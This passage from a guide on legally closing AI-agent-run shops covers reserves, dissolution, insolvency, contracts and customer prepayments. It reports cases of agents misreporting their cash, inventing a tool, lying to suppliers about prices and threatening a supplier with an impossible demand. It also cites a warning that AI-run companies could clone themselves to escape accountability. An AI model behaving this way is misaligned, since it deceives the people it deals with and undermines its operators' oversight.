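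The best remedy is to negotiate, before the shop opens, a clause that lets the tenant leave at any time on three months' notice. The $24,000 would then be a known cost. If the landlord will agree only to a break after 12 months, the operator would need a reserve of $117,000 ($21,000 plus 12 months' rent) before opening. The reserve should then fall by $8,000 with each month's rent the shop pays, until it reaches $45,000 after nine months.

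Setting aside $45,000 leaves the agent less to spend on stock and advertising, and a tighter loss limit closes more shops that would have recovered. An operator with plenty of other money might prefer to promise to cover the closing costs when the shop closes. That may be reasonable for a research company that wants to see what an agent does. But a promise protects everyone else involved less than money set aside, because the operator may run short of money at the same time as the shop, and may be less willing to pay once the shop has failed.

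### Where to keep the reserve

The FCA expects a firm, not its parent, to hold the money for the firm's wind-down. For a shop, that means an account in the name of the company that owes the rent and wages. The 2022 review also praised firms that required board approval to spend this money. The agent should have no card, password or payment tool for the account, and no one person should be able to empty it.

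A minimum balance in the agent's everyday account is a weaker arrangement, because late card charges can still draw on it.

If the shop has borrowed from the bank that holds its reserve, the bank may have a right of set-off, which lets it take the reserve to repay the loan. This can apply even when the reserve is in a separate account. An operator who needs a loan can keep the reserve at another bank.

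### Who carries out the plan

The agent that ran the shop is a bad choice to close it, especially if the shop is closing because the agent failed. In another of Backlund and Petersson's runs, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. An agent that misjudges its cash like this could close a healthy shop or promise creditors the wrong amounts.

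| Who | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | Knows the shop and can start the same day | May have no experience of leases or tax, and may be ending their own job |
| Second agent with narrow powers | Works quickly through long lists at little cost | May repeat the first agent's mistakes, and cannot sign for the company unaided |
| Outside firm | Has closed businesses before | Charges by the hour and has to learn how the shop worked |

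A second agent can do much of the clerical work. It can match invoices to deliveries, list the subscriptions and draft a letter to each supplier. It should not be able to place orders, offer discounts, alter the ledger or send anything that a person has not read.

The last restriction matters most in negotiations. One Vending-Bench agent, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked for the goods only once, before they arrived. It emailed the supplier every day with growing threats and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. A current model is unlikely to go that far, but the example shop's whole reserve depends on a landlord's goodwill, and one badly judged email could cost more than the agent saves.

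The second agent should also run on a different developer's model, to avoid the shared blind spots that Anthropic suspected in Project Vend.

**An outside firm** is worth hiring for tax, final accounts and disputes. At an assumed $250 an hour, the shop's $7,000 for fees would buy at most 28 hours, and a firm new to the business could spend most of them reading the agent's old messages to find out what it had promised. An up-to-date ledger saves that time. The operator should also agree a fixed fee with the firm while the shop is still healthy.

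**A caretaker** can do most of the rest if given wider powers than during a temporary stop. Permission to refund $100 and spend $200 a week is enough to keep a shop open for a few days but not to close it. Once the company's directors have decided to close, the caretaker could pay any item in the plan up to its listed amount, but would need a director's approval for anything else. A director, or someone the directors have authorised, signs the agreement that ends the lease.

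The caretaker also needs a reason to stay. Someone who expects to lose the job in eight weeks may leave for another after two, and the FCA lists both retention bonuses and costly replacements among the expenses of closing. A $2,000 bonus, payable once the last customer has been refunded and the landlord has the keys, would raise the example shop's reserve to $47,000. The bonus would cost much less than the third month of rent the shop would owe if nobody were left to clear the premises.

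For a shop of this size, it makes sense to have a caretaker in charge, an accountant for the filings and an agent for the lists. The operator can test this arrangement in a morning by switching off the agent, giving the deputy the plan and asking for the current list of debts, the notice terms of the lease, access to the reserve account and the letter to staff. The operator can then add whatever the deputy could not find to the plan.

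## Dissolution: ending the company in law

The company that owns the business stays on the public register after the agent has been stopped and the caretaker has paid the last bill. It goes on owing taxes and annual filings until someone formally dissolves it. Dissolving the company does not stop the agent, which can keep ordering candles in the company's name if it still has an email account and a working card.

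A supplier who fills such an order cannot sue the agent, because the law treats it as property (Michalski, 2018, *How to Sue a Robot*). The supplier would probably have to sue whoever left it running. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could also escape accountability deliberately, by cloning themselves. Dissolving one such company would not affect its copies.

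The operator should revoke the agent's access and save its records before closing the company. The records matter because a proper closure depends on finding everyone the company owes.

In the UK, dissolution is the last step, after the company has settled its affairs. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a company dissolves first and then has three years to settle its affairs.

### Closing a solvent company in Delaware

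The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets out the procedure in sections 275 to 282:

1. A majority of the board resolves to dissolve the company, and the holders of a majority of its shares vote in favour. If every shareholder agrees in writing, the board does not need to act, so a sole owner can start the process with one signature.
2. The company pays its franchise tax, a state charge on companies, and files a certificate of dissolution.
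3. For the next three years it still exists in law, but only to bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains. It may not carry on its old business.
4. It pays its creditors, or sets money aside for them, and gives the rest to the shareholders.

The third step covers a closing sale, but not an agent restocking the shelves and continuing to trade. If a lawsuit begins within the three years, the company continues to exist for that case until it is over.

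The company can deal with its creditors in two ways.

| | Notice and court approval | Plan of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| How creditors find out | A letter to each known claimant and notices in newspapers, with at least 60 days to reply | No special notice |
| Late claims | Lapse if the claimant received actual notice | Do not lapse for missing a notice deadline |
| Claims nobody has made yet | The court sets security for those likely to emerge within five years, or up to ten | The company makes provision for those likely to emerge within ten years |
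| Shareholders' risk | Ends after three years for claims not yet in court | Has no three-year cut-off |

Under the first route, a claimant whose claim the company rejects has 120 days to sue. The company must also offer security to anyone whose contract claim depends on a future event, as a claim under a price guarantee like Project Vend's onion contract would. A claimant who does not refuse the security within 120 days can be paid only from that security.

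A small shop with a few thousand dollars left would probably choose the plan, because the notice route requires a court application. The notice route is more attractive when an agent has made hundreds of promises, but its early deadline binds only claimants who received actual notice. A customer whose store credit appears only in a chat log will not get a letter unless somebody reads the log.

**What shareholders may have to return.** If a claim emerges after the company has distributed its money, each shareholder is liable for a proportionate share of the claim, up to the amount that shareholder received. Suppose the example shop's company has $30,000 left and pays $24,000 to the operator, who owns 80%, and $6,000 to an investor, who owns 20%. The operator would be liable for 80% of a later claim, up to $24,000, and the investor for 20%, up to $6,000.

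| Late claim | Operator returns at most | Investor returns at most | Claimant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |

Directors who follow either route are not personally liable to the company's creditors, but they cannot count on that protection if they empty the bank account instead.

### Closing a solvent company in the UK

A solvent British company can choose between a members' voluntary liquidation and striking off. A liquidation starts with a declaration of solvency, in which most or all of the directors swear that they have made a full inquiry into the company's affairs and believe it can pay its debts, with interest, within a stated period of no more than 12 months. The shareholders then vote by a 75% majority to wind up the company, and they appoint a licensed insolvency practitioner as liquidator. The liquidator sells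 the assets, pays the creditors and distributes the rest. The company normally dissolves three months after the liquidator files the final account.

A director who makes the declaration without reasonable grounds commits an offence. If the company fails to pay its debts in the stated period, the law presumes that the director had no such grounds unless the director proves otherwise. An agent's own accounts would be poor proof. If they left out $49,000 of store credit, an honest director could swear that an insolvent company was solvent. An exposure ledger checked against bank records and suppliers' confirmations would be much better evidence of a full inquiry.

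**Striking off** is cheaper because it needs no liquidator. The directors apply to Companies House, the UK's company registry, and send copies to creditors, employees and shareholders within seven days. The registrar publishes a notice and, unless someone objects, removes the company from the register after at least two months. The company must not have traded in the three months before the application, so even one online sale by an agent that someone forgot to shut down could make the application improper.

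Anything the company still owns when it dissolves, except property it holds in trust for others, passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* (ownerless property). That could include a bank balance, a web domain or an account at a wholesaler that only the agent knew about. If the agent had put $5,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, the Crown would legally own the money, but anyone with the key could still spend it. A former shareholder or unpaid creditor usually has six years from dissolution to ask a court to restore the company to the register, but doing so may cost more than the property is worth.

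The registrar can also strike off a company without an application if it appears to have stopped trading. One common sign is that nobody files accounts or answers letters. If an agent ignored official post, the registrar could therefore strike off a shop's company while the shop was still open, and the Crown would then own the stock on its shelves.

### When the company cannot pay

An insolvent company loses control of its closure. In the United States, Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code puts the company under a trustee, who sells the assets and divides the proceeds among the creditors. The case stops most separate attempts to collect debts. It does not dissolve the company, which remains on the register as an empty shell unless it goes through its state's dissolution procedure. Under section 291 of the Delaware Code, a creditor or shareholder of an insolvent corporation can instead ask the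 Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a receiver to take over the corporation's property and affairs.

The usual British procedure is a creditors' voluntary liquidation. The shareholders vote to wind up the company, the directors give the creditors a statement of what the company owns and owes, and the creditors can choose the liquidator. If the directors do nothing, a creditor owed more than £750 can ask a court to order a liquidation.

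In both countries creditors rank in a fixed order, and each group generally receives nothing until the group above it has received everything.

| Order | US Chapter 7 | UK liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders with security, from the asset that secures the loan | Lenders with a fixed charge, from the asset concerned |
| 2 | Costs of the bankruptcy, including the trustee's fees | Costs of the liquidation |
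| 3 | Recent wages up to a limit, some customer deposits and certain taxes | Recent wages up to a limit, then certain taxes such as VAT |
| 4 | | Lenders with a floating charge, which covers changing assets such as stock, after a share for ordinary creditors |
| 5 | Ordinary creditors, such as landlords and suppliers | Ordinary creditors |
| 6 | Shareholders | Shareholders |

Suppose the example shop's company enters Chapter 7 with $50,000 and no secured loans. The bankruptcy costs $12,000, and the full $15,000 owed to employees has priority, which leaves $23,000. US bankruptcy law caps a landlord's claim for future rent, in this case at one year's rent, which is $96,000. If the $4,000 owed to customers ranks as an ordinary debt, the ordinary claims total $100,000 and each creditor receives 23 cents on the dollar. The landlord gets $22,080, the customers get $920 and the operator gets nothing.

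On these figures, the landlord and the customers would both do better under the wind-down plan, and the operator can show the landlord this calculation during negotiations.

A trustee or liquidator can also end the agent's authority to act for the company, but without the agent's passwords, they may be unable to stop it from ordering more goods. The operator should hand over the register of agents and accounts on the first day.

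### What directors owe to creditors

The directors of a Delaware corporation must all be human, so software cannot be one, and a UK company needs at least one human director. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or close to it, or once an insolvent liquidation is probable. When such a liquidation becomes inevitable, the creditors' interests come first.

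Under section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, a court can order a director to contribute to a failed company's assets for wrongful trading. Wrongful trading begins when the director knows, or ought to conclude, that the company has no reasonable prospect of avoiding an insolvent liquidation or administration. The director's only defence is to have taken every step to minimise the creditors' loss that a reasonably diligent person would have taken.

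Suppose the example shop belonged to a British company, and its director should have seen on 1 March that the company could not be saved. Its debts then exceeded its assets by $20,000. The agent trades for ten more weeks, loses $1,000 a week and gives away $5,000 of store credit, so the shortfall is $35,000 when the liquidator takes over. The usual starting point for the director's contribution is the $15,000 increase. Putting the agent in close-only mode on 1 March would have prevented the free store credit and some of the trading losses.

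Delaware has no equivalent of section 214. Its Supreme Court held in *Gheewalla* (2007) that creditors of an insolvent corporation can sue its directors for breach of duty on the corporation's behalf, but not on their own behalf. Directors there may generally keep an insolvent business open if they honestly believe it can recover.

### Could a director blame the agent?

A director facing such a claim might argue, with some force, that the agent made the decision. Company law allows delegation, and nobody expects a supermarket's directors to approve every order. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its staff or carefully chosen experts. Liability for wrongful trading also depends on what the director could have known, and an agent can give convincing but false information, as Andon Labs' vending agent did when it described a purchasing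 tool that did not exist. If an agent hid a debt that left no trace in the bank records or the suppliers' accounts, a court might accept that a diligent director would have missed it.

The arguments on the other side are stronger. Courts applying section 214 judge directors by the functions the company entrusted to them, including those they did not carry out, so handing the cash forecast to an agent doesn't lower the standard. The High Court took a similar view of human delegates when it disqualified former directors of Barings Bank, which Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading destroyed in 1995. It held that directors who delegate must still supervise. Agents are also publicly known to make false reports, so a director who accepted one without checking would struggle to show diligence. Leaving the agent on was also a human decision, because the director could have stopped it at any time.

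An agent's conduct is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what the director could have known. That evidence could help a director who compared the agent's figures with the bank's every week and acted on the loss limit, but not one who never looked. The careless director would be safer in Delaware, where the courts ask whether the board made a good-faith effort to monitor the company and whether it ignored warnings. Good faith is harder for a creditor to disprove than ordinary care.

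### A company with no human in charge

All of this assumes that a human director or owner exists. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company without either. The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are its "members" and whose main rules come from a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

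1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody disputes that this is legal.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a piece of software determines. One possible objection is that such an agreement is too indefinite to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer ones.
3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC, which can own property like any other company.
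4. The founder leaves. The LLC now has no members, and the software controls it.

The dispute is about the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On this reading, a founder who plans to leave could first change the period to 90 years in the agreement.

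Bayern also argues that even if the 90 days did apply, dissolution would only begin the winding up, which can last for years. People who are not members could carry it out, under contracts that require them to follow the software's decisions.

The main critic is Matthew Scherer, whose objections in Scherer (2018), *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Bayern answers in turn.

| Objection | Bayern's reply |
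|---|---|
| New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons | The definition gives way where the context requires, and the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members |
| The statutes expect members or managers to run an LLC | The uniform act defines "member-managed" as "not manager-managed", so the label demands nothing |
| Courts would reject a company without humans as absurd | Virginia lets people form LLCs that have no members, and one-person companies once seemed just as odd |

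Rules like Virginia's mainly serve "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and leave idle until a client needs one. The Virginia example therefore does not necessarily show that a legislature has agreed to let an empty company trade.

Bayern's other argument is practical. Suppose software uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000, and the neighbours go to court eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. This problem is a good reason not to undo past sales, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the LLC to close.

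If a court required members, a founder could use either of two other structures. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or one LLC could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree to any change, while 20 are bound by contract always to vote no. At most 980 could then agree, so the software would stay in control. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such an LLC really differs from one with no members.

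In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki agrees that the technique works legally, but warns that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting its premises.

For a shop, the more immediate risk is to creditors, because a memberless LLC has nobody to add money when it runs short or to approve a settlement with the landlord. It is still subject to the law, and the state can regulate or dissolve it. Trading might also be difficult, because banks have to identify the people who control a company, and a landlord may want a guarantor. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, extends the inquiry to Germany, Switzerland and the UK, where the need for a human director is a further obstacle for an ordinary company.

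### DAOs that stop acting, and one that nobody defended

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are the closest real parallel to businesses run by AI agents. A DAO runs on blockchain code and the votes of people who hold its digital tokens. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as an LLC, and dissolves it if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The rule suits an organisation whose members have stopped voting. It would not dissolve a company whose faulty agent places a $40 order every 20 seconds, because the company would still be active.

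The money owed to creditors may also be gone before a DAO dissolves. *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster*, by metalex, criticised the Wyoming bill because members who withdraw their funds early can push a DAO toward insolvency and leave those who stay longer to face its creditors.

A DAO that never registers can still be sued. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, an American company, transferred control of its cryptocurrency trading platform to what became the Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, alleged that they did so to put the platform beyond the reach of the law. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 and delivered the papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared to defend the case. In June 2023 a federal court in California held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute and could be sued as an unincorporated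 association. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to shut down.

The court decided by default, so it never heard the best arguments for the DAO. The case still shows that an organisation can be sued without being registered as a company. The two founders had already settled, after the CFTC found them personally liable as members of the association. Before the judgment, Dhanani and Hausman (2023), in *Recent Enforcement Proceedings Against Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Liability Risk*, advised DAOs to consider whether to register as an LLC, and in which state. The founders' liability gives anyone who votes on a DAO's affairs a strong reason to favour registering.

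### Proposals for AI-run companies

Two governments have since proposed a legal form for companies run by AI, and both proposals keep a human or an ordinary company behind it. President Javier Milei of Argentina sent a bill to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Despite that headline, the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The promoter would have greater liability than the owner of an ordinary limited company.

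Under Delaware's more detailed proposal, state officials would supervise trials of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager and one human or Delaware company as its only member. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, had asked the state for documents about it in late October.

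*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026) would require an applicant to swear that it can terminate the agent and to submit a plan for winding down the trial, including after a suspension by the state. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve a company that had gone 30 days without an agent.

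The draft would also block Bayern's fourth step. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which rules out direct cross-ownership. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, so one of two LLCs that own each other might still be the member of an AIC. The member would at least have to name a human representative.

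The draft treats the company and its owner, the member, differently on whether "the agent decided" is an excuse. It presumes that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences, and that the company knows whatever the agent knows. The member is generally not liable for the company's acts if the company had adequate capital at the time. The test of adequate capital counts contingent debts and requires a minimum amount of cash. The protection does not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

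This protection is narrower than ordinary limited liability because the member must keep adding money to maintain adequate capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. If an agent gave away $49,000 of store credit and left the company with too little capital, the operator might have to make up the difference.

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, presented the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). In the commentary for Fortune (2026), they argue that a legal identity gives injured people a defined target for claims. Those people can collect only as much as the money behind the entity, so the capital rules are the most important part of the draft. The state has not yet set the minimum. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, also points to a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would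 run the scheme and Nay founded the firm that is building it.

The draft does not require anyone to wind up the AIC if its operator goes bankrupt. A bankrupt member automatically stops being the member, so the AIC dissolves just when its owner has no money to close it. Under the draft, a legal representative of the former member may wind up the company. A court could also appoint a receiver, whose fees would come out of whatever the company had left.

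## Contracts and customers' money when the business closes

Halting a business or deciding to close it does not end its contracts. If the business stops performing them, it is in breach and owes compensation, unless the contract, the other party or the law releases it from its obligations.

The caretaker can therefore start by listing every contract and choosing the cheapest of five options for each: perform it, cancel it under its own terms, negotiate an end to it, transfer it to another firm, or breach it and pay damages. In the table, the example shop closes with 24 months left on its lease and $2,000 of open supplier orders.

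| Contract | Likely exit | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goods worth $700, already on their way | Perform | $700 |
| Goods worth $1,300 that suppliers are still preparing | Negotiate, or breach | About $350 |
| Lease | Negotiate or transfer | $24,000 if the landlord accepts the wind-down plan |
| Software at $40 a month | Cancel under a clause | $40 |
| Art on consignment | Cancel under a clause | The artists' share of past sales |
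| Store credit and unfilled customer orders | Perform or refund | $4,000 |

### Supplier orders

Breaking a contract can cost a closing business less than carrying it out. Stock in the closing sale brings in a quarter of its cost, so the shop would lose $975 if it accepted the $1,300 of goods. If it refuses them, and the supplier spends $50 to find another buyer who pays $1,000, the supplier loses $350. A prompt offer of $350 would leave the supplier no worse off and avoid a dispute.

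Damages normally cover only the loss that the other side could not reasonably have avoided, a rule lawyers call mitigation. If a closing shop cancels an order for candles, the supplier cannot leave saleable candles in a warehouse and charge the shop for the whole order. A supplier with enough candles to serve both the shop and another buyer may still claim the profit it lost on the cancelled order.

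The damages also depend on whether the supplier can resell the goods. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's orders of 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. With enough notice, a wholesaler could have sold both to someone else, but napkins printed with the café's name would have had no other buyer.

Before negotiating, the caretaker should read what the agent told the supplier. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that an agent in an earlier vending-machine simulation lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. A real supplier that cut its price because of such a lie might have a claim for misrepresentation, and would have little reason to do the shop a favour.

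### The lease and a new tenant

California, where Andon Market trades, applies mitigation to leases. Section 1951.2 of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets a landlord whose tenant breaks the lease and leaves claim the unpaid rent, minus any loss the tenant proves the landlord could reasonably have avoided. Suppose the example shop's landlord re-lets the space after four months for $7,000 a month instead of $8,000.

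| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent for the remaining 24 months | $192,000 |
| Less 20 months' rent from the new tenant | −$140,000 |
| Letting agent's fee and repairs | $5,000 |
| **Landlord's claim** | **$57,000** |

The claim is less than a third of the remaining rent but $33,000 more than the wind-down plan allows for the lease. A shop that expected this outcome would need a reserve of $78,000 instead of $45,000.

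The tenant has to prove which losses the landlord could have avoided, so the caretaker should keep a record of every business that asks about the premises. The landlord can recover damages for rent due after the court's decision only if the lease provides for them or the landlord has already re-let the premises reasonably and in good faith.

Schorr Law, a property law firm, describes another option a California landlord may have, a lease clause that lets the landlord keep the lease in force after the tenant leaves and collect the rent as it falls due. The clause works only if the tenant may sublet or transfer the lease, subject to reasonable limits. It would then be up to the shop to find a replacement tenant, and it could owe $8,000 a month until it did. Similarly, the English Court of Appeal held in *Reichman v Beveridge* (2006) that a landlord who keeps the lease alive can normally sue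 for the rent without looking for a new tenant.

Transferring the lease does not always end the shop's liability. In the United States, the original tenant usually remains liable unless the landlord releases it. If a bakery took over the lease and failed after ten months, the shop could still owe the remaining 14 months' rent, or $112,000. Under most modern English leases, a permitted transfer releases the old tenant, but the landlord can often require that tenant to guarantee the new one.

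### Subscriptions, electricity and consigned goods

A monthly subscription usually ends with a month's notice, but an annual one may run until its renewal date even if no one uses it. The caretaker should cancel the agent's own tools first and keep the website, email and accounting software until the last customer has received a refund.

Utility contracts can last longer. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for the Stockholm café, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*. Skellefteå Kraft, a Swedish supplier, offers businesses fixed prices for one, two or three years, according to its *Summary of contractual terms and conditions for businesses* (2025). For an untested business, the shortest period is normally safest, even at a slightly higher price. An operator can require the agent to get approval for any contract longer than 12 months.

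Consignment deals, in which a shop sells goods that still belong to the maker, are often easy to leave. Under Matiz Press's terms, either side can end the deal with 14 days' written notice, and the maker pays for the return of unsold products. An agent that takes art on these terms adds little to the cost of closing if the shop has set aside the makers' share of past sales.

### Promises made by email or telephone

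An informal promise can be a contract. In most American states, a contract to sell goods for $500 or more is generally unenforceable without a signed written record, but an email can meet that requirement. English law has no such rule for goods. A promise of a gift is usually not binding in either country, so a customer has a stronger claim to credit they paid for than to a free hamper the agent offered by phone.

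A business that stops its agent could lose a good legal defence if nobody reads the agent's inbox. Suppose the agent orders $900 of candles by phone and the supplier then emails a confirmation. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a business that receives such a confirmation and does not object in writing within ten days generally loses the defence that it never signed anything. The caretaker should check the inbox daily and object to any order that does not match the records.

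### What insolvency changes

An insolvent company can drop its unprofitable contracts, but the other side still has a claim. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365*, a bankruptcy trustee may keep ("assume") a contract or reject it. The equivalent power in England and Wales is disclaimer, under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986 (*Winding Up of Companies Registered under the Companies Acts*).

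| | US rejection | Disclaimer in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The trustee, with the court's approval | The liquidator, by giving notice |
| Time limit | In Chapter 7, 60 days for most contracts and 120 for a shop's lease, unless the court allows longer | 28 days once the other side asks for a decision in writing, unless the court allows longer |
| Effect | Counts as a breach just before the bankruptcy began | Ends the company's own rights and liabilities from that date |
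| The other side | Claims damages as a creditor | Claims its loss as a creditor |

Rejection turns the company's future duties under a contract into a claim for damages, which ranks with the company's other old debts. It does not terminate the contract, as Troutman Pepper's *Creditor's Rights Toolkit* (2023) explains. If the landlord in the earlier Chapter 7 example re-let the shop and claimed $57,000 instead of $96,000, ordinary creditors would receive about 38 cents on the dollar instead of 23.

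The trustee must pay the rent on time until it rejects the lease, so waiting four months would use $32,000 of the example company's $50,000. A trustee with no buyer for the lease would therefore reject it quickly. If there is a buyer, the trustee can transfer the lease even if its terms forbid this, provided the new tenant gives adequate assurance of paying. Any arrears must be paid first, but the company is not liable for the new tenant's later breaches.

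According to Grant's *Disclaimer*, a British liquidator can disclaim a contract without court permission, but must normally disclaim all of it or none of it. Official guidance in *Disclaimers* advises acting quickly without giving up anything valuable by mistake. Disclaiming a contract leaves other people's liabilities in place, so a founder who guaranteed the lease still owes the rent, as the House of Lords held in *Hindcastle* (1996).

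Many contracts contain a clause that ends them if the customer becomes insolvent. Section 365 generally prevents the other side from using such a clause once a bankruptcy case has begun. In the UK, section 233B, in *Miscellaneous Provisions Applying to Companies Which are Insolvent or in Liquidation*, applies a similar rule to suppliers of goods and services. Suppliers also cannot demand payment of old bills as a condition of continuing to supply the company. A supplier can end the contract if the liquidator agrees or a court finds that continuing would cause it hardship. The exceptions mainly concern financial services, according to Pinsent Masons. An operator therefore cannot rely on these clauses to end contracts automatically if the company fails.

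### Deposits, gift cards and store credit

Customers who have paid in advance are creditors, though few know it. US bankruptcy law gives individuals priority for deposits on goods or services for personal or household use. The limit rose from $3,350 to $3,800 per person for cases begun on or after 1 April 2025, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025). Someone who paid a $5,000 deposit would have priority for $3,800 and an ordinary claim for the other $1,200.

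Courts disagree about whether money paid for a gift card is a "deposit" under the Bankruptcy Code. The Code does not define the term, as *Worley & Obetz, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020) noted in a dispute over prepaid budget plans. *In re WW Warehouse, Inc* (Rosenthal, 2004), a decision from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, held that money paid for gift certificates was a deposit. In 2016 another judge of the same court, Kevin Gross, reached the opposite conclusion in *City Sports Opinion and Order*, which concerned a failed sports retailer. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that Gross relied on the statute's wording and history.

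Gross found that Congress had discussed gift cards but left them out of the final House report, according to Troutman Pepper's *Unredeemed Gift Card Holders Denied Bankruptcy Priority Status*. The ruling also relied on earlier cases that had denied priority to store credit. Customers who have paid for a particular future service have a stronger claim to priority. Klayman and Felger's *What Constitutes a Consumer Deposit for Priority Treatment Under the Bankruptcy Code* describes a Delaware ruling that prepayments for future flights were deposits.

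In the example shop's Chapter 7 case, customers would receive all of their $4,000 with priority but only $920 without it. Store credit that an agent gave away would have a weak claim to priority, because nobody deposited any money for it. But if a court upheld $49,000 of such credit, ordinary creditors would get about 15 cents on the dollar instead of 23.

State law adds less protection than its wording suggests. Section 1749.6 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* requires issuers to hold a gift certificate's value in trust for the customer and to keep honouring the certificate in bankruptcy. But it doesn't require a separate account or give the customer a right to any specific property. In the Los Angeles Times' *Find out the gift card rules* (2008), an editor at *Consumer Reports* said that state laws, including California's, had failed to protect card holders in bankruptcies. The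 retailer Sharper Image filed for bankruptcy in February that year and stopped accepting gift cards in May, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports.

A solvent shop in California cannot cancel its gift cards by announcing that they expire on closing day, because *Civil Code section 1749.5* (Public.Law) bans the sale of gift certificates with an expiry date. The section also lets customers exchange a balance below $15 for cash. The threshold was $10 until April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Raises Gift Card Cash Out Threshold to $15* (2026). The caretaker needs enough cash for these requests and enough stock for customers to spend larger balances on.

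UK law has no equivalent priority for consumer deposits, so most customers who prepay a British shop rank as ordinary creditors.

Card chargebacks can put customers in a better position than their legal ranking does. If goods never arrive, the customer can ask the card issuer to reverse the payment. The issuer recovers the money from the shop's payment processor, which takes it from the shop. Customers often have around 120 days to complain, so claims may arrive after the caretaker has closed the accounts. In the UK, a credit card lender is also jointly liable for many purchases over £100.

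A payment processor that learns of the closure may hold back the shop's takings to cover customers' claims, which could leave the wind-down short of cash even if the shop owes customers very little. Prompt refunds reduce this risk. The caretaker should send each refund to the original card, because a customer refunded in cash might also get a chargeback for the same purchase.

### A separate account for prepayments

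The surest protection for customers is to keep their money separate from the company's funds until they receive their goods. In *Re Kayford* (1975), an English mail-order company in financial difficulty had put new customers' payments into a separate account. When the company went into liquidation, the High Court held that this money belonged to the customers and not to the general creditors.

A separate account alone may not protect customers' money. The company should state in writing that it holds the money on trust, keep a record of each customer's share, and never use the account for its own bills. If the example shop had done this, customers would have received their full $4,000 in the Chapter 7 case, regardless of how the court defined a deposit.

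A shop that keeps prepayments in a separate account until delivery cannot spend gift card money on stock, and that money may be a new business's cheapest source of cash. But spending it moves the risk of failure onto customers, who have no way to judge that risk. Software can automate almost all of this by transferring each prepayment to the account on the day of sale and releasing it on delivery. The agent should have no access to the account.

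### Suppliers who have not heard about the halt

The operator can end the agent's actual authority at once, but the agent keeps its apparent authority for as long as a supplier reasonably believes it may still place orders. In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jewellery shop had regularly paid for goods that the shop's manager ordered. The manager left, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and ran off with it. The owner had to pay because nobody had told the supplier that the manager had left.

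Messages an agent sent before it was stopped are also a risk. If the agent offered to buy 500 candles on Monday and the operator stopped it on Tuesday, the supplier could still accept on Wednesday unless the shop had withdrawn the offer.

The operator should therefore send a notice of halt to the landlord, the payment processor and every supplier the agent has dealt with. It should contain:

- the time from which the agent may no longer act for the company, and the email addresses, phone numbers and accounts it used;
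- the withdrawal of every offer that the recipient has not yet accepted;
- the recipient's open orders according to the shop's records, with a request to report anything missing;
- instructions for goods not yet sent;
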